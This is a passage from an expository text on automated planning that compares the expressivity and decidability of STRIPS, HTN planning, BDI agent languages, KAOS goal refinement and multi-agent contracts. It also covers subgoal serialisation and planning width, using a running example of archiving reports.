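If we treat each action as a letter, a plan is a word, and the set of all plans for a request is a formal language. Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, use this idea to compare what different kinds of HTN planning can express. Three classes of language matter here:

- A regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognise.
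- A context-free language is one that a grammar can generate using rules that each replace a single symbol, whatever surrounds it.
- A context-sensitive language is one that a nondeterministic program can recognise using memory proportional to the length of the word.

Every regular language is context-free, and every context-free language is context-sensitive, apart from technicalities about the empty word.

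STRIPS can express only some regular languages. Höller, Behnke and colleagues show in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* that it cannot require an action exactly twice in a row. Repeating a STRIPS action right away doesn't change the state, because the facts it adds are already there and the facts it deletes are already gone. If "check, check" reaches the goal, then so does "check". STRIPS also can't allow five of the six orders of three actions while forbidding the sixth. If five orders reach the goal, then no action removes anything that the sixth order or the goal needs, so the sixth order reaches the goal too.

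Conditional effects remove these limits because they let each action update a record of the automaton's current state, as in our earlier translation of history goals. STRIPS with conditional effects can therefore express exactly the regular languages.

These results depend on the names of the actions. A STRIPS model could require two checks if it had separate actions called first-check and second-check, but its plans would then be different sequences of action names. Höller and colleagues forbid renaming the actions afterwards because that would make several of the classes equivalent.

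HTN planning can go further because methods can be recursive. Suppose an agent has to open some number of nested folders and then close them all. The compound task visit has two totally ordered methods:

visit → (nothing)
visit → open, visit, close

The plans consist of n openings followed by n closings, for any n. No finite automaton can recognise this language, since that would require storing n, which has no upper bound. If every method and the initial network are totally ordered, HTN planning can express exactly the context-free languages. The methods work like grammar rules, and the preconditions and effects of the actions only intersect the result with a regular language, which leaves it context-free.

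Without a total order, the agent can interleave the subtasks of different compound tasks, as it does with our three reports. In a context-free grammar, everything derived from one symbol stays together. Partially ordered HTNs can therefore express some languages that are not context-free, even if the actions have no preconditions or effects. All HTN plan sets are still context-sensitive.

If no method is recursive, an HTN can express only finite sets of plans. An LTLf formula about the agent's actions can describe any finite set of plans, so a procedure without recursion does not need an HTN, though it is often easier to write as one.

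### What adding LTL changes

Lin and Bercher (2022), in *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL*, apply the same approach to STRIPS and HTN planning with temporal formulas. They use the star-free languages as one point of comparison. These are the regular languages built from single letters using union, concatenation and complement, without unlimited repetition, and they are also the languages that LTLf can define.

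When check is the only action, STRIPS alone cannot require exactly two checks, but the LTLf formula X X Last can. No LTLf formula can require an even number of checks, because LTLf expresses only star-free languages, which cannot distinguish odd from even repetitions. A conditional effect can impose this requirement by switching a fact between true and false at each check.

Adding an LTLf formula to a totally ordered HTN still leaves a context-free set of plans, because the formula only intersects that set with another regular language. But the formula can make a request much easier to write. For example, the archiving method does not have to mention other reports, because the separate formula G ¬two limits how the agent combines them.

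### Why general HTN planning is undecidable

Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that no program can always decide whether an HTN problem has a solution. Their proof relies on the fact that no program can always decide whether two context-free grammars generate a word in common.

Two grammars each become a compound task with totally ordered methods. The initial network contains both tasks, with no order between them. For each letter x, the first grammar's task uses the action first-x and the second's uses second-x.

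| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| first-x | ready | waiting-x | ready |
| second-x | waiting-x | ready | waiting-x |

The fact "ready" holds at the start and must hold at the end. After the first task produces a letter, the agent can do nothing until the second produces the same letter. A plan therefore exists exactly when the two grammars share a word. A planner that could always tell whether a plan exists could also tell whether any two such grammars share a word, which no algorithm can do.

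A program can still try decompositions one by one, and it will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. However, a program can always decide whether a given log of actions belongs to an HTN plan set, because every such set is context-sensitive. An auditor can therefore check whether a log complies with a procedure, even when the search for a compliant plan might never end.

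The construction needs recursion, interleaving and a fixed order within each task. Removing any one of these, or allowing task insertion, makes the problem decidable. The table covers models without variables.

| Formalism | Sets of plans it can express | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | Some regular languages | PSPACE-complete |
| HTN without recursion | Exactly the finite languages | Decidable |
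| HTN with task insertion | More than STRIPS, but not all regular languages | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Totally ordered HTN | Exactly the context-free languages | In EXPTIME |
| Unordered HTN | More than STRIPS, including some languages that are not context-free | PSPACE-complete |
| General HTN | Some context-sensitive languages | Undecidable |

*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* gives an upper bound of EXPSPACE (exponential memory), which later work tightened to NEXPTIME (exponential time on a nondeterministic machine). Task insertion helps because the planner can stop a recursion at the first opportunity and insert any missing actions.

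Lauer, Zhang and colleagues observe in *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (2026) that the hierarchy in an unordered HTN constrains only how many times each action occurs. They translate these constraints into linear equations on the counts, then into a planning problem with counters, and prove that any solvable problem has a plan of at most exponential length. A planner can search for such a plan one step at a time, storing only the current state and the counters.

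An unordered hierarchy can still produce ordered plans, because the actions' preconditions can impose an order. In our example, copy(r) must come before delete(r) because it needs the original, and check(r) must come between them because it needs both files. Removing the order from the method therefore leaves the same 1,680 plans. Lauer and colleagues give a recursive example with three actions, a, b and c. One method adds one of each action and repeats the task, and another ends the recursion. Preconditions force every a before every b and every b before every c. The same construction could require our plans to have n copies, then n checks, then n deletions. No context-free grammar can generate exactly the set of such plans for all n.

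### Hierarchical goal networks

In a hierarchical goal network, methods break goals into subgoals instead of tasks into subtasks. For example, a method for the goal arch(r) ∧ ¬orig(r) could have the subgoals arch(r) and then ¬orig(r). The planner works on one goal at a time. If the goal already holds, the planner drops it. Otherwise it applies a method or an action that helps achieve the goal.

Several of the earlier difficulties then disappear. If r1 is already in A, its goal holds and the planner moves on to the other reports without a special method. If r1 is in B, the planner drops the first subgoal and deletes the original. If the office adds a tool that moves a report in one call, the planner can use it immediately, because its effects achieve the goal.

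The tradeoff is that the planner no longer has to follow the procedure. Someone who wants every copy checked has to add a predicate such as checked(r), make it an effect of the check, and include it in the goal. In their HDDL paper, Höller and colleagues mention goal decomposition as a possible extension to the language and note that planners have already combined it with task decomposition.

### Procedures with a success condition

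CAN is a programming language for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which keep a set of beliefs and choose among ready-made plans as they act. CANPLAN adds the ability to plan ahead in the style of HTN planning. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, by Sardina and Padgham, describes both languages and a revised version, CANPLAN2.

A plan rule e : ψ ← P means that the agent may use the program P to handle the event e if it believes ψ. For the reports, we could write two rules:

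archive(r) : true ← copy(r); check(r); ?intact(r); delete(r)
archive(r) : true ← slow-copy(r); check(r); ?intact(r); delete(r)

The test ?intact(r) blocks the program unless the agent believes the copy is intact. If the first program is blocked, the agent can try the second.

The languages attach a success condition to a procedure with the construct Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f). The agent uses P to achieve φₛ, and gives up if φ_f becomes true. Here is how a CANPLAN2 agent handles Goal(moved(r1), !archive(r1), no-access), where !archive(r1) posts the event and moved(r1) means arch(r1) ∧ ¬orig(r1):

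| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The ordinary copy is corrupt | Switch to the slow copy |
| A program finishes, but r1 has not moved | Start again with both programs available |
| A colleague finishes moving r1 | Stop and count the goal as achieved |
| The agent learns that it has no access to the archive | Stop and count the goal as failed |

An HTN solution is complete when its last action is done, whereas this goal is complete when the agent believes the success condition.

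CAN and CANPLAN agents can pursue a blocked subgoal for too long. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a thirsty agent goes to buy a can of soda and finds that the shop has only water. An agent in AgentSpeak, an older BDI language, may abandon the whole goal of quenching its thirst. A CAN or CANPLAN agent may wait indefinitely for more soda. A CANPLAN2 agent buys water, because it can drop a blocked subgoal when the goal above it has another plan. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that an agent can still forever repeat a plan that always runs but never achieves its goal. For the reports, we could prevent this by making φ_f true after three failed attempts.

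BDI agents normally act without looking ahead, so they may start a procedure that they cannot finish. CANPLAN's construct Plan(P) makes the agent find a complete decomposition of P before it starts acting on P. CANPLAN2 drops the planning goal if no such decomposition exists. The search does not use the rules for switching plans and restarting goals, which apply only while the agent is acting.

The success condition can also cut a procedure short. Suppose the agent has copied r1, and a colleague deletes the original before the agent checks the copy. This makes moved(r1) true, so the agent stops and counts the goal as achieved, although it has not checked the only remaining copy. With the plain event !archive(r1), the agent would be unable to complete the check, which needs the original, and the missing step would show up as a failure.

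## When a set of subgoals amounts to the goal

An HTN method breaks a task into subtasks, but HTN planning does not check that the subtasks achieve the task's purpose. If we use subgoals with a formal meaning, we can prove before the agent starts that achieving all of them achieves the original goal. The standard tests come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do. In its KAOS method ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied"), engineers split a system's goals into subgoals until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each one.

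### Entailment, consistency and minimality

Let P be the parent goal, S₁, …, Sₙ the subgoals, and Dom a set of stated facts about the domain, such as that copying a report requires the original. The symbol ⊨ means that every history that satisfies the left-hand side also satisfies the right-hand side. A split is correct, as van Lamsweerde defines it in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, if it meets these conditions:

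| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | {S₁, …, Sₙ, Dom} ⊨ P | Achieving all the subgoals achieves the parent |
| Consistency | {S₁, …, Sₙ, Dom} ⊭ false | At least one history achieves all the subgoals |
| Minimality | {Sⱼ with j ≠ i, Dom} ⊭ P, for each i | Without any one subgoal, the parent no longer follows |

Whether a set of subgoals entails the goal can depend on the domain. Suppose r1 must end in A (archived copy only), and the subgoals are F arch(r1) and F ¬orig(r1). In our domain these are enough, because no action removes a file from the archive or restores an original. But if we add a cleanup tool that deletes old files from the archive, the agent can copy r1 and delete the original, and the tool can then delete the copy. Both subgoals are satisfied, because each condition held at some point, but the report is lost.

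**Consistency.** Suppose the parent goal is to move all three reports without losing any, and the subgoals are to end in AAA, to make all the copies before deleting anything, and never to have two reports in both places. As shown earlier, no history satisfies all three subgoals. A tool that tests only entailment will still accept this split, because an impossible set of subgoals entails everything, including the opposite of the parent goal.

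**Minimality.** Suppose r1 must end in A and at least one version of it must exist throughout. Someone writes three subgoals:

- arch(r1) holds at the end,
- ¬orig(r1) holds at the end,
- G(orig(r1) ∨ arch(r1)).

We can drop either the condition on arch(r1), because the other two imply it, or the "always" condition, because in our domain a report that ends in A was never lost. We cannot drop both, because the agent could then delete the report. Anyone pruning subgoals therefore has to remove one at a time and test again. A superfluous subgoal does not stop the others from achieving the parent goal, and it can be worth keeping as a safeguard against mistakes in the domain model.

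### Refinement patterns

Proving entailment in temporal logic is tedious, so KAOS has a catalogue of ready-made splits. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, introduced these patterns. Somebody proves each pattern once, and anyone who fills in its conditions gets the proof for free. Here are two common ones, where C W T means that C holds until T does, or to the end if T never does:

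| Pattern | Parent goal | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | G(C → F T) | G(C → F M), G(M → F T) |
| Cases | G(C → F T) | G(C → F D), G(C ∧ D → F T), G(C → C W T) |

Van Lamsweerde applies the second pattern to a train that must reach the next block of track. C means that the train is on its current block, D that the signal is set to "go", and T that the train is on the next block. An engineer might write only the first two subgoals, that the signal eventually changes to "go" and that a train with a "go" signal eventually moves on. The pattern also includes the missing third subgoal, that the train waits on its current block.

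Without the third subgoal, our example has the same gap. "The archive eventually opens" and "if a report is waiting and the archive is open, the report eventually gets archived" do not guarantee that the report gets archived, because a colleague might delete it while the archive is closed. With the third subgoal, the report either gets archived before the archive next opens or is still waiting when the archive opens. If it is still waiting, the second subgoal guarantees that it eventually gets archived.

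A program can also look for a history that satisfies

S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬P.

Any such history is a counterexample to the split. In the train example with incomplete subgoals, a tool called FAUST found a history in which the train goes back to the previous block. FAUST searches only histories up to a chosen length, with a fixed set of objects, so it can find mistakes but cannot prove there are none.

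### Subgoals within an agent's control

A split can pass all three tests and still give an agent something it cannot do. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, therefore describe each agent by the variables it can monitor and the variables it can control. At most one agent controls each variable. An agent can realise a goal S if some rule for setting its controlled variables, based only on what it has observed so far, gives

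RUN(agent) = HIST(S),

where RUN is the set of histories the rule allows and HIST is the set of histories that satisfy the goal.

The two sets must be equal because an agent could otherwise satisfy some goals by being far too strict. A pump controller that cannot measure the water level could ensure the pump is on whenever the water is high by never turning it off. An archiving agent that cannot tell which reports are confidential could avoid archiving confidential reports by archiving nothing.

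Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that an agent can fail to realise a goal for exactly five kinds of reason, and they offer ways to repair each. Applied to archiving, these might be:

| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot observe something | Copy each report when its author has finished it | Authors set a "finished" flag, and a separate subgoal requires the flag to be accurate |
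| The agent cannot control something | The auditor reads every archived report | The agent notifies the auditor, and the auditor reads every report in the notices |
| The goal depends on the future | Keep any original that someone will request next week | Keep the originals that people have already reserved |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | Archive each report within a minute, even if the archive is offline | Keep the archive online, or make an exception for when it is offline |
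| The goal has no deadline | Archive each report eventually | Set a deadline |

Several repairs add a subgoal for someone else. In KAOS, a requirement is a subgoal for the software, and an expectation is a subgoal for a person or device that the software cannot control. The complete argument for a goal has the form

Requirements, Expectations, Dom ⊢ P,

where ⊢ means that P can be proved from the left-hand side.

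The argument holds only if its expectations and domain facts are true. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the example of an autopilot that must enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot can't observe this directly, so they split the goal in two. A sensor must send a pulse when the wheels turn, and the autopilot must enable reverse thrust when it receives the pulse. This split works only if the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. On a wet runway the plane may aquaplane, moving without its wheels turning. The sensor and the autopilot then both achieve their subgoals, but reverse thrust stays off.

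### Proof obligations at every split

In *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees*, Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini (2008) build this kind of proof into the description of an agent's behaviour. Each goal in the tree has a satisfaction condition, and the leaves are goals the agent can achieve with a single action. An operator at each split determines how the agent uses the subgoals, for example in sequence, as alternatives or in a loop. Each split also generates a proof obligation, a formula that must be proved.

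A small numerical example comes from Mermet, Simon and colleagues, in *Specifying, Verifying and Implementing a MAS*. The parent goal is x′ = 2x + 2, where x is the value before and x′ the value after. The agent first adds 1 and then doubles the result. If t is the value in between, the obligation is

(t = x + 1 ∧ x′ = 2t) → x′ = 2x + 2,

which is true because 2(x + 1) = 2x + 2.

This proof assumes that nobody else can change x between the two steps. For a variable that other agents can change, the obligation leaves out what the first step achieved. Suppose an agent first makes arch(r1) true and then deletes the original without changing the archive. Write arch* for the value of arch(r1) between the steps. Without a lock, the obligation is

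(¬orig′ ∧ (arch′ ↔ arch*)) → (arch′ ∧ ¬orig′),

which we cannot prove, because another agent may have removed the copy. Another version of the sequence operator locks chosen variables between the steps. If it locks arch(r1), we can add arch* to the left-hand side, and the formula becomes provable.

Loops need a different proof, which must identify a quantity that falls on every round, even if the subgoal fails, and show that the parent goal holds when the quantity reaches its minimum. "Retry the copy until it works" has no such quantity if the copy can fail forever, and it is not a strong solution for the same reason.

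Each proof obligation concerns only one goal and its immediate subgoals, so a designer can replace one branch without proving the rest of the tree again. Conditions that must always hold are also easy to prove, because only the actions at the leaves change anything. If each of those actions preserves the condition, so does the whole tree.

When an agent depends on someone else, the designer marks the subgoal as external and links it to a goal in another agent's tree. In one example, a teacher needs to enter a locked classroom. Unlocking the door is an external goal that belongs to the holder of the pass key, and opening it is the teacher's own. The designer has to prove that

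- the key-holder's goal cannot fail,
- achieving it unlocks the teacher's door,
- the key-holder will eventually get to it while the teacher waits.

The general proof also requires that the key-holder is always running its tree, and that no agents depend on each other in a circle.

Mermet and colleagues tested the approach on a scenario in which one robot collects garbage on Mars and another burns it. The collecting robot's tree has an external goal, because that robot must wait for the other to pick up the last piece before dropping a new one. Earlier work had verified the scenario by checking every case on 5 × 5 grids with two pieces of garbage. The proofs for the trees cover grids of any size with any amount of garbage.

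### Assume-guarantee contracts

Assume-guarantee contracts, such as ContrAgent's contracts on tool calls, pair what an agent may rely on (α) with what it must ensure (β). The agent fulfils the contract if all its histories satisfy α → β.

Suppose one agent copies the reports and marks them as ready, and another deletes the originals. Nobody else can do either.

| | May rely on (α) | Must ensure (β) |
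|---|---|---|
| Copier | Nobody removes files from the archive | Every report marked as ready has an archived copy |
| Deleter | Every report marked as ready has an archived copy | No report is lost |
| Both together | Nobody removes files from the archive | No report is lost |

The deleter can fulfil its contract by deleting only the originals of reports marked as ready. Its assumption does not appear in the bottom row because the copier guarantees it. In general, we can combine two contracts under a joint assumption α if α implies α₁, and α together with β₁ implies α₂. Then α gives β₁, and α and β₁ together give β₂.

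We can also replace an agent without checking the whole system again, as long as the new agent needs no extra assumptions and still ensures everything the old one did. A faster copier that needs 10 GB of free disk space would not qualify unless something else guarantees the space.

Contracts that depend on each other in a circle can fail to achieve the goal even when every agent keeps its promise. Suppose one agent promises to archive r1 if r3 is eventually archived, and another promises to archive r3 if r1 is. If both do nothing, neither breaks its promise, and neither report is archived. Circular promises can work if they are about never breaking a rule. Suppose each agent promises to follow the rule at the next step if the other has followed it so far. If both follow it at the start, then by induction both follow it at every later step.

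### Two agents and one limit

Now suppose two agents share the job of moving the reports. Agent 1 has r1 and r2, and agent 2 has r3. Across the whole job, at most one report may be in both places at once. It seems natural to give each agent the same rule for its own reports, but this does not work:

| Step | Agent | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | OOO |
| 1 | 1 | copy(r1) | BOO |
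| 2 | 2 | copy(r3) | BOB |

In BOB, each agent has one report in both places, so each has followed its own rule, but together they have two reports in both places. The overall rule, G ¬two, forbids three pairs of reports from being in both places at once. Agent 1's rule covers only the pair r1 and r2, and no agent's rule covers the pairs that include r3. BOB is therefore the counterexample, so the split fails the entailment test.

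Telling each agent to look before it copies is not enough, because both could look while the state is OOO, see no problem, and then copy.

**Dividing the limit.** If agent 1 may have k₁ reports in both places and agent 2 may have k₂, the total is at most k₁ + k₂. If the overall limit is two, each agent can have an allowance of one. If the limit is one, an agent must sometimes have an allowance of zero, and it cannot move anything then because every report is briefly in both places between the copy and the deletion. The agents therefore have to take turns. For example, agent 1 could have the allowance until it has moved r1 and r2, and then pass it to agent 2.

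Dividing the limit between agents can also be stricter than necessary. If the overall limit is two, 54 of the 90 six-step plans respect it, but only 30 of those give each agent at most one report in both places. In the other 24, agent 1 could safely have used agent 2's spare allowance.

**Adding a lock.** The agents can instead share a lock that only one of them can hold at a time. Let lock₁ and lock₂ mean that agent 1 or agent 2 holds it. The subgoals are

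| Responsible | Subgoal |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | G((both(r1) ∨ both(r2)) → lock₁) |
| Agent 1 | G ¬(both(r1) ∧ both(r2)) |
| Agent 2 | G(both(r3) → lock₂) |
| Lock service | G ¬(lock₁ ∧ lock₂) |

These entail G ¬two. If two reports were in both places, either both would belong to agent 1, which its second subgoal forbids, or they would belong to different agents, and both agents would then hold the lock.

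For the original limit of one, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Six-step plans it allows | Of these, plans that break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent limits its own reports | 30 | 24 |
| Agent 1 has the allowance first, then agent 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The agents share a lock | 6 | 0 |

The lock allows every acceptable plan, but it makes the agents depend on each other. If agent 1 copies r1 and then crashes while holding the lock, agent 2 can never move r3. With several locks, two agents can each hold one and wait forever for the other's. Mermet and colleagues' proofs assume that such deadlocks do not occur, so a designer who uses locks has to rule them out separately.

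### What to copy, divide or check on the whole

A set of separate rules is enough only if every combination of behaviours that the rules allow, in every possible interleaving, satisfies the overall condition. This suggests different treatments for different conditions:

| Treatment | Kind of condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it to every agent | Each action can comply on its own | Never open the personnel folder; check every copy before deleting the original |
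| Divide it among the agents | It limits a total | Money, disk space, number of reports in both places |
| Check it on the whole | It depends on how the agents' results fit together | Move all the reports or none; write summaries that do not contradict each other |

Some conditions can belong in different rows, depending on how the agents act. Agents could all follow the same rule about the overall limit if each could check the total and make its copy in one uninterruptible step. A deadline can be copied to agents that work at the same time, but must be divided among agents that work one after another. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's example, an ambulance service must mobilise an ambulance within three minutes of a call. If recording the call takes up to f minutes, choosing an ambulance g minutes and mobilising it h minutes, then f + g + h must be at most 3.

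A limit on the chance of failure can be divided in the same way. If the chance of losing any report must be at most 10%, two agents can each have a limit of 5%. The chance that at least one of them loses a report is at most the sum of their individual chances, even if their failures are correlated.

The goal "move all the reports or none" can't be usefully divided between two agents if copies can fail, because whether agent 1 should finish its move depends on whether agent 2 can finish too. If agent 2 can't, agent 1 should leave its originals in place. Someone has to check whether all the copies succeeded before either agent deletes an original.

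### Goal models that delegate to language models

*Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, July 2026) proposes specifying LLM agent systems with goal models in a notation called i+. Each model shows each agent's goals, how the goals split into subgoals and alternatives, and what agents delegate to one another. The designer then translates the model into IndiGolog, a logic-based programming language for agents.

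In their example, a meeting scheduler, a conventional program organises the work and delegates two parts of it. A language model emails the participants and turns their replies into lists of times that are available, preferred or possible if necessary. A constraint solver then picks the meeting time. The language model cannot invent its own strategy for the whole job, and its output has a fixed format that the program can check. The IndiGolog interpreter can also search for runs that break a rule, such as a run that picks a time before every important participant has given their constraints.

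In KAOS terms, the design relies on an expectation that the lists match what the participants meant, like the expectation that a plane's wheels turn exactly when it is moving. If someone writes "any day but Tuesday" and the model lists Tuesday as available, the output has the right format, but even a solver that works correctly may choose a time the person ruled out.

The example also depends on outside events. In the code for collecting replies by email, the organiser waits for everyone to respond, with no time limit, so one person who never replies can block the meeting. A deadline would fix this, but the designer would then have to decide what the goal requires when a reply is missing.

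Banihashemi and colleagues present part of the goal model and part of its translation into code. They report no experiments and leave open whether language models interpret people's messages accurately enough for the design to work.

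## When subgoals can be achieved one at a time

A planner that works on subgoals one at a time can go wrong even if the subgoals together entail the goal, because achieving one subgoal can undo or block another. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls subgoals serialisable if the planner can achieve them in some order without ever violating one it has already achieved.

We can split the task of moving the three reports into two subgoals: every report has an archived copy, and no originals remain. This order works because once every report has a copy, each is in B or A, and the agent can still delete any remaining originals. In the reverse order, if the agent deletes all the originals while some report has no copy, that report is in N and the goal is unreachable.

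We can also split the goal by report into moving r1, moving r2 and moving r3. These subgoals are serialisable in any order. Both splits lead to AAA. With the first, a planner that takes the shortest way to each subgoal goes through BBB, which breaks the rule about duplicates. With the second, it deletes one original before copying the next report, which breaks the precaution of making all the copies first. The choice of subgoals can therefore determine which history the planner produces when the person never said which one they wanted.

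### Forced and reasonable orders

In *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, Koehler and Hoffmann (2000) distinguish two reasons for achieving a fact B before a fact A. They define both in terms of every reachable state in which A has just become true and B is false.

| B should come before A | Condition in all those states |
|---|---|
| Forced | No plan achieves B |
| Reasonable | No plan achieves B without undoing A, at least temporarily |

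Every forced order is also reasonable. In the archive, the order of arch(r1) before gone(r1) is forced, where gone(r1) means that the original no longer exists. Violating a forced order makes the task impossible to complete, while violating one that is only reasonable makes the plan longer.

Deciding whether either order holds is PSPACE-hard, so in the worst case it is as hard as planning itself. Koehler and Hoffmann therefore use a quicker test that finds some of the reasonable orders. It puts B before A if every action that adds B without deleting A needs a fact that can never hold together with A.

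In the archive example, only copy(r1) adds arch(r1), and it requires orig(r1), which can never hold together with gone(r1). The test therefore puts arch(r1) before gone(r1). The action delete(r1) also requires orig(r1), but orig(r1) can hold together with arch(r1), so the test does not put gone(r1) before arch(r1).

We can't use the test to establish that the order is forced. Koehler and Hoffmann did not pursue forced orders because many benchmark problems are invertible, which rules them out. Agents that delete files or send emails can't always undo those actions, so forced orders remain possible for them.

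### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known example of interfering subgoals is a puzzle that Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The agent must build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time and only blocks with nothing on top of them. The natural subgoals are on(A,B) and on(B,C).

Here is what happens to a planner that considers only its current subgoal and returns to any subgoal it has broken:

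| Move | Starts with on(A,B) | Starts with on(B,C) | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C, achieving on(B,C) | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B, achieving on(A,B) | B to the table, undoing it | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table, undoing it | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B, achieving on(A,B) | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table, undoing it | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
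| 7 | | A onto B | |

Achieving on(B,C) before on(A,B) is reasonable, because once A is on B, the agent can't move B without taking A off. But the plan in the middle column starts with on(B,C) and takes longest. The planner chose the right subgoal but achieved it the wrong way, by putting B on C while C was still on A.

Whether the two subgoals are serialisable depends on how we read Korf's definition. They are serialisable if it requires only one suitable way of achieving on(B,C), since the shortest plan never undoes a subgoal, but not if every way must be suitable. A planner that commits to the first plan it finds for each subgoal needs the stricter condition.

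Korf blames the choice of subgoals. If on(C,table) is added as a subgoal and achieved first, the planner builds the tower from the bottom up in three moves.

### Subgoals that every known method breaks

This repair doesn't work for some problems. Once part of a Rubik's Cube is solved, placing the next piece usually requires moving pieces that are already in place. Korf notes that all the published solutions temporarily violate earlier subgoals. Subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the solution" would technically avoid this, but nobody had a way to recognise such a state without brute-force search.

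Counting the correct pieces does not help either. Korf computed the distance to the solution from all 3,674,160 states of the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and found an average of 8.76 moves. He tested four plausible measures of progress, including the number of correct pieces. None identified a set of states even one move closer than average, and the states that looked nearest to solved were further away than average.

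He solves this by searching in advance for macros, which are fixed sequences of moves. A macro may disturb the solved pieces along the way, but it restores them by the end and puts one more piece in place. The program then achieves the subgoals one at a time, applying one macro for each. Its solution is at most n times as long as the shortest one, where n is the number of subgoals.

This works for a puzzle because only the final state matters. If an agent's goal includes a rule such as G(orig(r1) ∨ arch(r1)), a macro that briefly removes the only copy of r1 breaks the rule even if it puts the copy back.

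### Judging a plan before filling in the details

A planner can save work by first making an abstract plan that ignores some details. It must then determine whether it can fill in the missing details.

In the early 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang named the downward refinement property. An abstraction has this property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can turn any abstract plan into a solution by inserting actions between its steps. If the detailed problem is solvable, the planner can therefore commit to the first abstract plan it finds.

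If we ignore the precondition that an original must exist, all 720 orderings of the three copies and three deletions count as abstract plans. Only 90 are executable. The other 630 delete at least one report's original before copying it, and no inserted action can restore the original, so the abstraction lacks the property.

Now suppose copying also requires the archive to be open, and the agent can open it at any time. An abstraction that ignores only this requirement does have the property, because the planner can put "open the archive" at the start of any abstract plan.

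Angelic semantics, which Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe introduced in 2007, instead judges each abstract plan separately. It describes a high-level action h by the set Reach(s, h) of states in which the agent can end up if it starts in s and chooses how to carry out h. For two actions in a row,

Reach(s, h₁; h₂) = the union of Reach(s′, h₂) for all s′ in Reach(s, h₁).

Some way of carrying out the plan reaches the goal if and only if this set contains a goal state. The name refers to the assumption that whoever makes the choices is on the agent's side. If copies can fail, the agent no longer chooses every outcome, so a goal state in the set doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach the goal.

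Finding the exact set often takes a lot of computation, so the planner can use two approximations. An optimistic set includes every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. A pessimistic set includes only reachable states but may miss some. Suppose the action transfer(r) copies report r and then lets the agent choose whether to delete the original. Deletion needs permission, and the planner has not yet checked which reports have it. After three transfers from OOO, the optimistic set contains the eight states with every report in A or B, and the pessimistic set contains only BBB.

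| Goal | In the optimistic set | In the pessimistic set | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reports have copies | yes | yes | The plan can succeed |
| All three reports have moved (AAA) | yes | no | Check the permissions |
| r3 has no copy in the archive | no | no | Discard the plan |

An HTN method lists the steps of a task without describing what they achieve, so it supports none of these conclusions by itself.

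These sets describe where a plan ends, but we can include rules about its history by adding a record of the past to the state. Suppose archive-all stands for any of the 90 six-step plans. If we add the earlier automaton's "ok" and "broken" states, archive-all can reach (AAA, ok) and (AAA, broken). Reaching (AAA, ok) means that some version of archive-all follows the rule about duplicates, so the planner can establish this before finding any of the six that do.

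### Planning width

Even if subgoals never interfere, each one may be hard to achieve. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) measures this difficulty with a number called width. Width is based on a search, IW(k), that explores states in order of distance from the start and keeps a state only if it makes some set of at most k facts true for the first time.

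Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, give a slightly more general definition. A collection T of sets of facts is admissible if

- at least one set in T holds at the start,
- every shortest plan for a set in T either is a shortest plan for the whole problem or becomes a shortest plan for another set in T when we add one action.

The width is the smallest k for which some admissible collection contains only sets of at most k facts. Problems solvable in at most one step have width 0, and unsolvable ones have infinite width. If a problem has N facts and width k, IW(k) finds a shortest plan after expanding at most Nᵏ states. If b is the largest number of actions available in any state, the running time is at most proportional to bN²ᵏ⁻¹, which is polynomial in the size of the problem for fixed k.

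Moving one report has width 2. The sets {orig(r1)}, {arch(r1)} and {arch(r1), gone(r1)} form a suitable collection, and their shortest plans have zero, one and two steps. Single facts are not enough, because the agent can make any one of them true in at most one step, while moving the report takes two.

Moving m reports takes 2m steps, and only a set of 2m facts takes that long to achieve, so the width is 2m. The guarantee therefore gets worse with each added report, although the job only repeats one easy task. Lipovetzky and Geffner found that many benchmark domains have small width when the goal is a single fact, which suggests splitting larger goals.

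### Policy sketches

A policy sketch is a formal way to write down such a split into subgoals. It uses features, which are true-or-false properties or numbers that a program can compute from a state. Each rule in the sketch has a condition on the current features and describes how they should change. Features the rule does not mention must stay the same. A state that fits this description is a subgoal.

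For the archive, let u be the number of reports that are not yet in A. A first attempt is

{u > 0} → {u decreases}.

From OOO, this rule accepts AOO as a subgoal. It also accepts ANO, in which r1 has moved but r2 is lost. The goal is unreachable from ANO, so the width of that subproblem, and therefore of the sketch, is infinite. We can fix this by adding a feature that counts lost reports. The rule doesn't mention this feature, so its value has to stay at 0.

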